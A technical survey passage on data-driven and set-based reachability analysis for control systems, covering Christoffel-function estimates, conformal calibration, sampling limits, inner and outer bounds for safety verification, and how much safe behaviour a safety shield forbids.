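A box cannot show a hole or a gap in the reachable set. Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, draw more flexible shapes. Let $z(x)$ be the list of all products of the state variables up to degree $k$, and let $\hat{M}$ be the average of $z z^{T}$ over the samples. The *inverse Christoffel function* is

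$$C(x) = z(x)^{T}\hat{M}^{-1}z(x).$$

With one variable and degree 1, $C$ equals $1 + (x-m)^2/s^2$, where $m$ is the mean of the samples and $s$ is their standard deviation. It is small near the samples and grows away from them. With higher degrees, $C$ can also rise inside a hole or between separate pieces. The estimate consists of all states where $C$ is no larger than its highest value on the samples, so it contains every sample.

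Their theorem guarantees that the estimate misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{5}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta} + \binom{n+2k}{n}\ln\frac{40}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree $2k$, and it limits how far the shape can bend to fit the samples. Devonport and colleagues tested the method with $k = 10$ on the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two variables. For $\varepsilon$ = 5% and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, the binomial coefficient is 231 and the formula requires 156,626 samples. The computation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a machine with 96 processor cores. The estimate followed the edge of the cloud of samples and left out an empty region within it.

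Devonport and colleagues conclude with 99.99% confidence that the estimate misses at most about 1% of the probability. This guarantee is very cautious, since only about one of 46,052 fresh samples fell outside the estimate. The exact binomial formula gives a much smaller limit of about 0.03% at the same confidence.

A longer study, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021), reduces the number of samples. Its third algorithm draws samples in batches and stops when a bound computed from the data is tight enough, so the number is not known in advance. For $\varepsilon$ = 10%, it used 11,000 samples instead of 70,307 on the Duffing oscillator, and 6,000 instead of 14,587 on a quadrotor model.

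### Calibrating on fresh samples

Tebjou and colleagues reduce the number further with *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold using samples that played no part in fitting the polynomial:

1. Fit $C$ to a training set.
2. Compute $C$ on $N$ fresh calibration samples.
3. Use the highest of these $N$ values as the threshold.

The estimate misses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability only if all $N$ calibration samples fall outside the region of highest $C$ that holds probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So with confidence $1-\delta$, the missed share is at most $1-\delta^{1/N}$, regardless of the number of variables or the degree. For the Duffing oscillator, with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, 405 calibration samples are enough, in addition to the training samples.

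Tebjou and colleagues also question the proof of the original theorem, which they restate as a conjecture. They object that the same samples determine both the polynomial and the threshold. The theorem still appears to be sound, because it rests on the kind of bound that holds for all sets in a class at once, including a set chosen after seeing the data. The objection would matter if the bound held only for one fixed set. The theorem requires many samples because its bound must cover the whole class.

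They apply the same limit to their own variant without a separate calibration set, but the limit is more doubtful there because its proof requires a score that does not depend on the calibration samples.

The rates reported for the four squares measure how much unreachable area the estimates included. One of them, for a different scoring method, is 92.9%. Only 75% of the test region is unreachable, so the rates must be shares of the unreachable area.

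| Samples (of which calibration) | Missed probability, at 99% confidence | Unreachable area included, degree 6 | Degree 10 | Degree 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (200) | at most 2.3% | 44.6% | 20% | 12.4% |
| 10,000 (2,000) | at most 0.23% | 49.5% | 39.5% | 7.2% |

The degree-6 estimate is worse than the convex hull of the four squares, which would include about 42% of the unreachable area. The probability guarantee is the same for every degree within a row, so it doesn't measure this kind of error. Tebjou and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times, with 200 calibration samples each time. The missed share exceeded 2% in 6 runs, fewer than the 10 that the confidence level allows.

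### Checking a learned value function

Random tests can also check a neural network that has learned a value function, such as one trained with DeepReach. In 2024 Lin and Bansal applied scenario optimisation and conformal prediction to this problem. The simplest check draws $N$ random states from the region of interest and simulates the system from each one under the control that the network recommends. If the network assigns positive values to states it classifies as safe, the check then accepts only states whose value is positive and higher than that of every state that failed.

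Only one number, the threshold, depends on the samples. After $N$ simulations, with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region consists of states that the check accepts but that fail. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and a one-in-a-million risk that this bound is wrong, 13,809 simulations are enough, regardless of the number of state variables. Because $\varepsilon$ is a share of the whole region, up to 1% of the accepted states may fail if they fill only a tenth of it.

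A single badly learned spot can raise the threshold and exclude many safe states. Ignoring the worst few failures can avoid this, but it weakens the guarantee. For example, ignoring the worst ten of 13,809 simulations loosens the limit from 0.1% to about 0.25%. Similar counting can bound how often a shield intervenes needlessly.

Without a disturbance, each successful simulation also shows, up to numerical error, that the system can stay safe from that one state. With a disturbance, the test covers only the disturbances the simulator applied. If the simulator applies the worst disturbance predicted by the network, an error in the network can cause the test to miss a worse one.

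### From probability to distance

An estimate that misses only 0.1% of the probability may still be far from some reachable states. If the reachable set has a long thin spike, few samples land in it, and the estimate can leave out the whole spike. A dangerous state at the tip would then be outside the estimate even though the guarantee holds.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, give conditions that rule this out for systems without inputs:

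- The initial set is not too thin anywhere. Every small ball centred in the set has at least a share $\kappa$ of its volume inside it. For a box, $\kappa$ is $1/2^n$, the share at a corner.
- The distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most $e^{\mu T}$ over the horizon $T$. If trajectories converge, $\mu$ can be negative.
- The sampling density is at least $\rho$ times the uniform density everywhere in the initial set.

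Let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. For small enough $r$, the ball of radius $r$ around any reachable state then has a probability of at least

$$\rho\,\kappa\left(\frac{r}{e^{\mu T}R}\right)^{n}.$$

If an estimate were more than $r$ away from some reachable state, it would miss the whole ball of radius $r$ around that state. An estimate that misses less probability than any such ball contains must come within $r$ of every reachable state. Enlarging it by $r$ then gives an outer bound, with the same confidence as the bound on the missed probability. This doesn't limit how much unreachable space the estimate contains.

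The ball's probability falls exponentially as the number of variables grows. The table values are for uniform sampling, $\kappa = 1/2^n$, 99% confidence and a tolerance of $r = e^{\mu T}R/20$. The third column combines the formula above with the conformal limit.

| State variables | Lowest probability of a ball | Calibration samples that are enough | Samples that every method needs in the worst case |
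|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 | 7,400 | 780 |
| 6 | 1 in 4 billion | 19 billion | 125 million |
| 12 | 1 in 17 billion billion | 77 billion billion | 8 million billion |

The last column comes from a lower bound that Liu and colleagues prove. If the number of independent samples is below

$$\frac{1}{2\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\mu T}R}{2r}\right)^{n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta},$$

then for every method there is some system that meets the conditions and for which the method's error exceeds $r$ with probability greater than $\delta$. The proof uses two initial sets that differ only in a small pointed tip. Unless a sample lands in that tip, the data look the same for both, and any single estimate must be wrong by more than $r$ for at least one of them.

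The result requires at least two state variables, a tolerance below one sixteenth of $e^{\mu T}R$ and a sufficiently small $\kappa$. It applies to methods that use only independent end states, so it doesn't limit methods that use the equations or choose new samples based on earlier ones. It is also a worst-case result. A disc has no pointed tips, so its reachable set may need fewer samples.

The conference version by Liu and colleagues had stricter conditions, excluding initial sets with outward corners, such as boxes, and using a nonnegative constant $L$ that limits how fast the rate of change varies between nearby states. For a system that spirals inwards, a bound based on $L$ predicts that the error grows about 3,800-fold over two seconds, but the measured error fell to 13% of its initial value. The newer bound correctly predicts this decrease.

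In experiments on simulated robot arms, the error also fell more slowly as the dimension increased. For an arm with four state variables, it fell roughly as $N^{-0.33}$, so halving it took about 8 times as many samples. With eight variables, it fell roughly as $N^{-0.22}$, and halving it took about 25 times as many. A heuristic that moves samples towards the edge of the cloud reduced the error with 3,000 samples by 59% for four variables, but by only 13% for eight. The conference version reported a slower decrease in error for the same kinds of arm, so the exact rates depend on the setup.

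These results do not cover systems with a disturbance that varies over time. In the example $\dot{x} = w$, the probability of reaching a state near the ends of the reachable set depends on how the simulator draws $w$, and with independent draws it is practically zero.

### Simulating only the extreme trajectories

When the equations are known, one can work out which disturbances lead to the edge instead of waiting for chance to produce them. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, do this for systems of the form

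$$\dot{x} = f(t,x) + g(t,x)\,w,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are smooth, the disturbance can push the state in every direction, and its values come from a convex set with a smooth, curved boundary, such as an ellipsoid. The initial set is a single point or has the same kind of shape.

A trajectory that ends as far as possible in some direction must satisfy *Pontryagin's maximum principle*, a standard result in optimal control. At every moment, the disturbance pushes as far as it can along a direction $p$, which changes according to its own differential equation,

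$$\dot{p} = -\bigl(\nabla f + \nabla g\,w\bigr)^{T}p.$$

For a linear system, this reduces to $\dot{p} = -A^{T}p$, the same rule that the directions followed in the ellipsoid method. The initial direction of $p$ determines the whole trajectory. Lew and colleagues prove that the end states from all initial directions have exactly the same convex hull as the reachable set.

For $\dot{x} = w$, the only directions are up and down. The corresponding constant disturbances, 0.1 and −0.1, take the state to 1 and −1. These two simulations are enough to determine the whole interval, while a million random ones covered about a tenth of it.

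With more variables, software can try only finitely many directions. The hull of the resulting end states lies inside the true hull. If every direction is within a distance $\delta$ of a sampled one, the error is at most $\bar{L}\delta$, where $\bar{L}$ is an upper bound on how fast the end state changes with the starting direction. Enlarging the sampled hull by this amount gives an outer bound on the reachable set. The boundary of the true hull is smooth, so Lew and colleagues also prove an error limit proportional to $\delta^2$.

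Suppose a point in the plane starts at the origin and the disturbance can move it at up to one unit per second in any direction. After one second the reachable set is a disc of radius 1. With 20 evenly spaced directions, the simpler limit on the error is 0.157, but the actual error is 0.012. With 40 directions, the actual error falls to 0.003, a quarter as much. Both limits are guaranteed only if their constants are proved and the simulations are accurate.

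If the initial and disturbance sets are boxes, their corners violate the smoothness assumption. Lew and colleagues therefore run the computation twice, replacing each box first with a rounded shape just inside it and then with one just outside it. The two results bound the true hull from inside and outside, and the bounds converge as the shapes approach the boxes. The number of directions needed still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, though much more slowly than if one sampled the disturbance at every time step.

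A bound on the convex hull can settle some safety questions about the reachable set itself. If the unsafe states are those beyond a single flat limit, such as a maximum speed, the hull crosses the limit exactly when some reachable state does, so an inner bound on the hull that crosses the limit proves a violation. This fails if the unsafe region lies in a hollow of the reachable set, such as the gap of a horseshoe, because the hull includes the hollow and the reachable set doesn't.

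## When a verifier cannot prove safety, is the danger real?

When a verifier computes only an outer bound, as in *Power System CBFs*, its failure to prove safety could mean either a real danger or a false alarm. An inner bound on the same reachable set can prove that the danger is real. Even when it does not, the outer bound can be no looser than the gap between the two.

### Three verdicts

A verifier with both bounds has three possible verdicts:

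- safe, if the outer bound misses the unsafe set at every time up to the horizon
- unsafe, if the inner bound meets the unsafe set at some time
- undecided, if the outer bound meets the unsafe set but the inner bound does not

Goubault and Putot prove that the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are correct for systems with inputs. A "safe" verdict holds for every allowed input, but "unsafe" means only that some initial state and some input lead to an unsafe state. This is a real danger if the input is a disturbance or an unknown parameter. If the controller chooses the input, the verdict shows only that a bad choice would lead to an unsafe state.

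The function $x^2 - x$ has range $[2,6]$ on $[2,3]$. The mean-value formula gave the inner bound $[2.25, 5.25]$ and the outer bound $[1.25, 6.25]$. Suppose values at or above some threshold are unsafe.

| Unsafe from | Does the outer bound meet the unsafe set? | Does the inner bound meet it? | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5.5 | yes | no | undecided | unsafe |
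| 6.1 | yes | no | undecided | safe |
| 6.5 | no | no | safe | safe |

The verdict is the same for 5.5 and 6.1, although the danger is real at 5.5 and a false alarm at 6.1. The line-plus-remainder formula gave tighter bounds that settle both cases. Its inner bound, $[2, 5.75]$, proves that 5.5 is unsafe, and its outer bound, $[1.75, 6]$, proves that 6.1 is safe.

The closer the threshold is to the range's true maximum of 6, the more accurate the outer bound must be. To prove safety for a threshold of 6.1, the outer bound's upper end must be less than 0.1 too high, and for 6.01, less than 0.01. With a threshold of exactly 6, the range touches the unsafe set at a single point. An algorithm whose errors shrink but never vanish would then never prove either safety or danger, because its inner bound always stops short of 6 and its outer bound always extends past it.

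Wetzlinger and colleagues automate the tightening of both bounds for linear systems. Their verifier sets an initial error limit from a few simulations and computes the bounds to that accuracy. If the result is inconclusive, it uses the distances between the bounds and the unsafe set to choose a new limit, always between 10% and 90% of the old one. They describe the method as sound and complete, but cases where the reachable set only touches the unsafe set are an exception.

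### Limiting the excess

An inner approximation "can be helpful to state the quality of the outer approximation", as *General inner approximation of vector-valued functions* (2013) notes. The argument is short. Write $w$ for the width of a set along some coordinate. Since $I \subseteq R \subseteq O$, the reachable set is at least as wide as the inner bound, and therefore

$$\frac{w(O)}{w(R)} \le \frac{w(O)}{w(I)}.$$

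The left side is the true conservatism of the outer bound, which nobody can compute without knowing $R$. The right side uses only computed sets. In the example, the right side is $5/3 \approx 1.67$, so the outer bound is at most 67% too wide. It is actually 25% too wide, since $5/4 = 1.25$. The same inequality holds for volumes.

Only one end of the range matters for a threshold. The true maximum lies between 5.25 and 6.25, so the outer bound overshoots it by at most 1, and the actual overshoot is 0.25.

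Chen and colleagues round outer widths up and inner widths down, so their width ratios can serve as certificates of this kind. Their ratio of about 0.8 for the jet engine at time 4 proves that the outer bound is at most about 1.25 times too wide. For the Shimizu–Morioka system, a chaotic model with three variables, the ratio at time 1.2 was about 0.3 when the initial set was a simplex (a triangle generalized to more dimensions). It was about 0.1 when the initial set was an ellipsoid, so the outer bound could be up to ten times too wide. When the inner bound is empty, as for the Rössler system at time 1.6, there is no certificate. Ratios against a box around simulated states, like those of Ren and colleagues, don't limit how conservative any outer bound can be, because they are calculated without one.

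A certificate for widths needs only two points that are proven reachable. In the example, $f(2) = 2$ and $f(3) = 6$, so the range is at least 4 wide, and the certificate improves from 1.67 to 1.25, the exact value. For a differential equation, the two points would be the ends of two trajectories, each with a proven error limit. A certificate for volumes needs a whole region of reachable states, because a finite number of points has no volume.

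### A wide gap has two possible causes

A ratio of ten between the bounds could mean that the outer bound is ten times too wide, that the inner bound is ten times too narrow, or anything in between. Suppose a verifier knows only that a function on $[-1,1]$ equals 0 at the midpoint and has slope between −2 and 2. The mean-value formula gives the inner bound $\{0\}$ and the outer bound $[-2,2]$. These bounds are the same whether the function is constant, in which case its range is $\{0\}$ and the inner bound is exact, or $2x$, in which case its range is $[-2,2]$ and the outer bound is exact.

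Simulations can help show which bound is loose. If some simulated states land close to the edge of the outer bound, the outer bound is nearly tight in that direction and the inner bound needs improving. If they all stay close to the inner bound, the outer bound is probably loose, but this is not a proof, since a sample can miss a thin part of the reachable set.

### What an inner bound adds to one failing simulation

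One failing run with a proven error limit proves that the system is unsafe. An inner bound that meets the unsafe set, here called a *witness*, gives more information. With the threshold at 5, the inner bound proves that the function takes every value from 5 to 5.25. So the function exceeds the threshold by at least 0.25 at some input, and more than one input causes a failure. Every input between about 2.79 and 2.85 produces one of these values.

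A witness can also show that the danger persists whatever a disturbance does. In Goubault and Putot's car example, an ordinary inner bound proved that the car can pass 0.95 within four seconds. The controller sets the acceleration to $-K_p(x-1) - K_d v$, where $x$ is the position, $v$ is the speed, $K_p$ lies within 0.05 of 2, and $K_d$ lies within 0.05 of 3. A robust inner bound proves that the car can pass 0.95 for every $K_d$, given a suitable $K_p$ and starting state. The corresponding bound for every $K_p$ does not reach 0.95.

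The paper's conclusion that some settings keep the car below 0.95 from every start, drawn from an outer bound on the minimal set, is wrong for constant settings. The equation has an exact solution, which shows that even the slowest car, with $K_p = 1.95$, $K_d = 3.05$ and the least favourable start, passes 0.95 after 3.995 seconds. The danger therefore exists for every constant setting, which the inner bounds could not prove. The error probably comes from using sets that each cover a single instant. With the fastest settings, the car passes 0.95 between 3.32 and 3.56 seconds, depending on its start. With the slowest settings, it passes between 3.72 and 4.00 seconds. These ranges don't overlap, so there is no instant at which every setting can have the car at exactly 0.95. The single-instant sets therefore leave this position out, although every car reaches it.

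An inner bound can also prove that *some* trajectory reaches a goal, if the bound intersects the goal. An outer bound that lies inside the goal at some time proves that *every* trajectory reaches it, but this is often too strict a requirement when the goal is small and the operator can choose the starting state. If the outer bound also misses the obstacle at every time, the trajectory that reaches the goal avoids the obstacle, because all trajectories do. Proving that only some trajectories avoid the obstacle isn't enough, since the one that reaches the goal might be one that crashes.

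If the inner bound contains the whole goal, every state in the goal is reachable, which Goubault and Putot call *sweep-avoid*. In their example, a cannon fires a bullet over a wall 2 units high, which the bullet passes between times 0.4 and 0.6. The outer bound does not touch the wall. The robust inner bound contains the whole target, which spans heights from 3 to 4 and times from 0.75 to 1, so a gunner who knows the bullet's mass can hit any point in it. This could matter in path planning, for instance if a vehicle must be able to visit every part of an area.

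The cannon example also has a moving target. The robust inner bound overlaps it at times from 0.3 to 1.2, so at any of these times the gunner can hit some part of it, whatever the mass. The outer bound overlaps it from 0.3 to 1.35, so no shot can hit the target outside that period. Between 1.2 and 1.35, the bounds don't settle whether the gunner can hit it. To prove that a moving target is fully covered, the inner bound would have to contain the target's whole height range at each moment.

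### Finding the initial state

An inner bound proves that every unsafe state in it can be reached from some initial state, but it does not identify which one. An engineer needs that initial state to reproduce the failure. For a system without inputs, the engineer can find it by picking an unsafe state from the inner bound and simulating the system backwards in time.

Chen and colleagues give a way to prove that a state is reachable. While computing the forward motion, they also construct, with little extra work, a polynomial with error limits for the backward motion over each time step. Chaining these polynomials takes a state at any time back to a box of possible initial states. If the whole box lies in the initial set, the state is certainly reachable. In their jet engine example, the initial set is a triangle in which both variables are at least 0.9 and their sum is at most 2. The point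 (0.95, 0.95) moves to about (0.829, 1.017) after 0.04 seconds, and the backward calculation from there gives a box inside the triangle.

Backward calculations magnify errors when trajectories converge, but the backward run only needs to suggest an initial state. A forward run with proven error limits can then confirm that this state leads to the unsafe set, and the same convergence shrinks the forward errors. Starting the backward run from a state well inside the unsafe set helps because it leaves room for the forward enclosure to fit.

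Some methods track where each reachable state came from, so they can skip the backward run. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) preserves this information for nonlinear systems and reports that doing so significantly reduces the time needed for falsification, the search for initial states and inputs that violate a specification.

For linear systems without varying inputs, finding the initial state that leads to an unsafe state is simple. Goyal and Duggirala, in *On Generating A Variety of Unsafe Counterexamples for Linear Dynamical Systems*, write each initial state as a centre plus multiples of some basis vectors. They simulate the centre and one extra point per basis vector, so a system with $n$ variables needs at most $n+1$ simulations. The reachable set at each time step has a new centre and new vectors, but the allowed multipliers stay the same. Using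 an unsafe state's multipliers with the original centre and vectors therefore gives its initial state.

Goyal and Duggirala use this to look for the most informative failures. When a controller overshoots its target, its designer wants to know how far and for how long, and an arbitrary failing run may show neither. To find the *deepest* failure in a chosen direction, they solve one linear program for each time step at which the reachable set meets the unsafe set, and keep the deepest result. Finding the *longest* failure requires an extra check, because three consecutive reachable sets may all meet the unsafe set even though no single trajectory is unsafe at all three times. The algorithm combines the constraints on the multipliers from all three steps and checks whether any choice satisfies them together. The results hold only at the chosen time steps and assume exact simulations, ignoring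 rounding errors.

When inputs vary over time, running the system backwards requires knowing the input, which the existence proof does not provide. The verifier of Wetzlinger and colleagues proves that a violation exists without returning the trajectory that causes it.

### Unsafe sets that involve several variables

Inner bounds on separate coordinates can produce a false witness, because values that are reachable separately may not be reachable together. Suppose two tanks share 10 litres of water, each can hold between 2 and 8 litres, and a state is unsafe if both hold more than 7. The square $[2,8]^2$ meets the unsafe set, but the unsafe set contains no reachable state.

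Separate bounds can still provide a witness if the unsafe set depends on only one coordinate, or if the inner bound on one coordinate meets its unsafe range and the outer bounds on the others lie wholly within theirs. Goubault and Putot apply the same logic to a goal for their quadrotor. The inner bound proves that some trajectory reaches a roll angle of 5 degrees within five seconds, and the outer bound proves that no trajectory, including that one, exceeds a pitch angle of 0.15 degrees. The test fails for the two tanks because the outer bound on the second tank, $[2,8]$, is not wholly above 7. In such cases a witness requires a joint inner bound.

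### Searching for failures instead

Falsification tools look for a failing run by testing many initial states and inputs, chosen at random or by an optimiser that steers towards the unsafe set. They can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists. Akinwande and colleagues write that industry uses this kind of sampling widely because it scales well, but that it cannot give formal guarantees.

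Search and inner bounds miss different dangers. For $x^2 - x$ with the threshold at 5.5, the mean-value inner bound missed the danger, but about 10% of the inputs fail, so 50 random tests find a failure with a probability of 99.5%. Now suppose that in the last section's example, $\dot{x} = w$, states above 0.5 are unsafe after ten seconds. For the simulator that keeps drawing a new random $w$, 0.5 is more than 27 standard deviations from the mean, so random tests will practically never reach it. The inner bound from constant disturbances is $[-1,1]$, which proves that unsafe states are reachable. A search that also tried constant disturbances would find them too, so whether a search finds a danger depends on how well it chooses its inputs.

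Published refutations by inner bounds include systems of considerable size. Wetzlinger and colleagues tested their verifier on models of a module of the International Space Station, for which the safe and unsafe cases differ in the limit on the output:

| Model | Truth | Two-sided verifier | Rounds of tightening | Three other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 273 states, no varying input | safe | 4.3 s | 1 | 1.3 to 29 s |
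| 273 states, no varying input | unsafe | 10 s | 4 | 0.07 to 29 s |
| 270 states, 3 varying inputs | safe | 75 s | 2 | 10 to 59 s |
| 270 states, 3 varying inputs | unsafe | 191 s | 3 | 10 to 48 s |

In the unsafe cases, the other tools only showed that they could not prove safety. This is a much easier task, and the result would have been the same for a false alarm. The paper includes no tests of a search-based tool on these models, so it doesn't show whether search would have found the violations faster.

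The verifier also cannot prove a system unsafe if some state variable has no initial uncertainty and no uncertain input affects it, because the reachable set is then flat and the inner bound is always empty. This happens in the paper's example of a self-driving car that follows a planned path, since the model includes the exactly known path among its states. The verifier took 64 seconds to prove the car safe, but it could not have refuted an unsafe plan. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that such cases are easy to detect in advance and suggest using random or optimisation-based search for them. They also suggest running a search alongside the verifier in general, because it may find a violation sooner and would supply the concrete failing trajectory.

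## How much safe behaviour does a shield forbid?

No shield can guarantee safety from a state outside the maximal controlled invariant set, so the best possible shield allows exactly the states in that set. A real shield enforces a smaller set, and comparing it with an outer bound on the maximal set gives an upper limit on how much of the maximal set the shield leaves out. This limit covers only states, and bounding how often the shield overrides its controller, or how much performance is lost as a result, takes further work.

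### Why no shield can do better

If a shield keeps a system safe for all time, the states the system can visit under it form a safe controlled invariant set, because the shield's action in each state leads to a state in the same set. Any union of such sets is also safe and controlled invariant, because each state can keep the control that worked for it before. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one, and it contains every state the system can visit under any such shield, however much memory or computing power the shield has.

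The argument assumes that the shield guarantees safety permanently and with certainty. A shield that guarantees safety for only ten seconds, or with 99% probability, can allow more states. If there is a disturbance, the cap is the largest set in which some control can keep the system, whatever the disturbance does. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability*, calls this set the *discriminating kernel*.

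The certificate that limits a verifier's excess has a counterpart for shields. Let $S$ be the set that a shield enforces, $S^*$ the maximal set and $O$ an outer bound on it. Then

$$\frac{\text{volume}(S)}{\text{volume}(S^*)} \ \ge\ \frac{\text{volume}(S)}{\text{volume}(O)}.$$

The left side is the share of the safe states that the shield permits, so the right side certifies a minimum for that share.

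A car drives at speed $v$ towards a wall $d$ metres away, where $d$ is at most 5, and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so the maximal set is $v^2 \le 4d$. An engineer who knows only that the maximum braking is between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s² can get the inner bound $v^2 \le 3.2d$ by assuming the weaker brakes and the outer bound $v^2 \le 4.8d$ by assuming the stronger ones. The inner bound is controlled invariant because, under full braking, $v^2$ falls at the rate $4v$ and $3.2d$ only at the rate $3.2v$, so a car on the edge of the set moves inwards.

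The area under the curve $v^2 = cd$ from 0 to 5 metres is $7.454\sqrt{c}$, which gives 13.33 for the inner bound, 14.91 for the maximal set and 16.33 for the outer bound. The engineer can certify that the shield permits at least $13.33/16.33 = 81.6\%$ of the safe area. The true figure is 89.4%. A tighter outer bound of $v^2 \le 4.2d$ would raise the certified figure to 87.3% without any change to the shield.

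### Cutting down and growing out

Two iterations approach the maximal set from opposite sides. Write $\text{Pre}(S)$ for the states from which some control leads into $S$ in one step. The first iteration starts with the set $K$ of all states that satisfy the constraints, and in each round removes the states from which no control leads to a remaining state:

$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{n+1} = K_n \cap \text{Pre}(K_n).$$

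After $n$ rounds, the remaining set $K_n$ consists of the states from which the system can stay safe for $n$ steps. No round removes a state of the maximal set, so every $K_n$ is an outer bound on it. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, by Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, cites a 1972 result by Bertsekas that the sets shrink to exactly the maximal one if $K$ is closed. A shield cannot use a set from before that point, because it may still contain states from which the system cannot stay safe forever.

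The second iteration starts from a known controlled invariant set $E_0$ and adds the safe states from which a control leads into it:

$$E_{n+1} = E_n \cup \bigl(K \cap \text{Pre}(E_n)\bigr).$$

Every $E_n$ is controlled invariant, since one control takes each new state into the old set. A shield can therefore use it as an inner bound at any stage.

For the car, time can run continuously instead of in steps. Cutting down over $t$ seconds removes the cars that hit the wall within that time even under full braking. A car with $v > 2t$ is still moving after $t$ seconds of full braking and has covered $vt - t^2$ metres, so it remains in the set if $v \le t + d/t$. A car with $v \le 2t$ remains if $v^2 \le 4d$. Growing starts with the cars at rest and, over $t$ seconds, adds every car that can stop in that time without hitting the wall. These are the cars with $v \le 2t$ and $v^2 \le 4d$.

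| Time $t$ | Area grown from cars at rest | Area left after cutting down | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.92 | 27.48 | 17.9% |
| 1 s | 9.33 | 17.33 | 53.8% |
| 1.5 s | 12.75 | 15.27 | 83.5% |
| 2 s | 14.67 | 14.92 | 98.3% |
| 2.24 s | 14.91 | 14.91 | 100% |

Both iterations finish after $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ seconds, which is how long the fastest car that can still be saved needs to stop.

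Either iteration can fail to reach the maximal set in finitely many rounds. Growing finds only states from which the system can get to the starting set. If a system never moves, every safe state stays safe, but a starting set that contains only the state 0 never grows. Cutting down may need infinitely many rounds. If the state doubles at each step and must stay in $[-1,1]$, the remaining interval halves each round without ever reaching the maximal set, which is the single point 0.

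Numerical error also affects which bound the software computes. If it rounds outwards as it shrinks the set, every iteration gives an outer bound. If it rounds inwards, the intermediate sets may be neither inner nor outer bounds, but if the process reaches a set that no longer changes, that set is controlled invariant. Grid methods for the maximal set, like those for value functions, often don't control the direction of the error, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that they can classify unsafe states as safe.

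### Bracketing the set with boxes

Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) use both iterations at once in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*. They first look for a function $V$ such that, wherever $V = 0$, some control makes $V$ strictly decrease. If the region $V \le 0$ lies within the constraints, the system can stay in it forever, by the argument used for the edge of the car's set. They find such functions around resting points, where a linear approximation of the system is accurate.

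They then divide the rest of the constraint set into boxes and examine each one with interval arithmetic:

1. Pick a control at random and enclose all trajectories from the box over a fixed time. If they obey the constraints throughout and end in the certified region, add the box to that region.
2. Otherwise, enclose the trajectories under all controls. If they all end outside the constraints or in boxes already excluded, exclude this box as well.
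3. If neither test succeeds, halve the box and try again.

An unlucky choice of control can delay the proof for a box but cannot make it wrong.

Monnet and colleagues' example is a car with a weak motor on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. Its position must stay between 0 and 12 and its speed between −6 and 6. Finding the first certified regions took 10 seconds, and classifying the boxes down to a precision of 0.1 took 83 minutes. They plot the certified, excluded and undecided regions but report no areas. Dividing the certified area by the combined certified and undecided areas would give a permissiveness certificate for a shield that enforces the certified region.

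### Linear systems with more variables

Dividing the state space into boxes becomes impractical beyond a few variables. For linear systems, the ellipsoid algorithm of Kaynama and colleagues can handle more, but it computes only an inner bound, so they had to measure its accuracy against a grid calculation. On the double integrator with 13 time steps, 8.7% of all grid points were in one of the two computed sets but not the other. With 377 steps, this fell to 2.4%. The constraint set was a disc, which fills at most 79% of any square around it, so the errors were at least 11% and 3% of the maximal set.

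Finer steps help because they reduce the margin by which the algorithm first shrinks the constraint set. The margin fell from 0.058 to 0.002, compared with a disc radius of 0.5. On a four-variable model of a Boeing 747, the algorithm took about 10 minutes and the grid took 5.4 hours. The seven-variable anaesthesia problem, which covered a 30-minute operation, took 986 seconds, and only 15 of the 30 directions tried gave a non-empty ellipsoid.

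Mitchell describes an alternative that gives inner and outer bounds from the same calculations. For linear systems that move in steps, with convex constraints, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe for a given time is convex. An optimiser finds the furthest point of this set in each of several directions, and the convex hull of these points is an inner bound. Because each point is the furthest in its direction, the set cannot extend beyond the flat surface through that point at right angles to the direction. Together, these surfaces form an outer bound. The method has handled a model of heat flow with 20 variables. When Mitchell compared the approaches in 2015, nobody had adapted this one to continuous time, and disturbances appeared to require much harder optimisation problems.

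Most digital controllers measure the state only at intervals and hold their control constant in between, so a shield for one should not be judged against a safe set that requires faster reactions. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, compute bounds for this case. They start at a state known to be safe, draw a ray in a random direction, and repeatedly halve the segment between a point that passes a safety test and one that fails until it is short. A point passes if they find a sequence of constant controls that keeps the simulated state in a constraint set, which they shrink to allow for motion between measurements and simulation error. The true safe set is convex, so the convex hull of the points that pass is an inner bound. They also compute an outer bound to measure how conservative the inner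 one is, and use it to choose the next rays. Their largest example has 12 state variables.

### Complete up to a margin

When an algorithm returns an empty set, the designer can't tell whether no state can be kept safe or the algorithm is too coarse. Brown and colleagues partly resolve this for nonlinear systems whose control enters linearly. They call a set *robustly* controlled invariant with margin $r$ if, from every state in it, some control leads to a state inside the set and at least $r$ from its edge. Their algorithm shrinks the constraint set, rounding inwards, and always stops. The result contains the largest set with margin $r$ and lies inside the true maximal set. An empty result therefore proves that no set with margin $r$ exists, and using smaller boxes reduces this margin.

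Some safe systems have no margin. In a system that never moves, for example, every set is controlled invariant, but a state on the edge of a set stays on the edge. An empty answer would still satisfy the guarantee for such a system.

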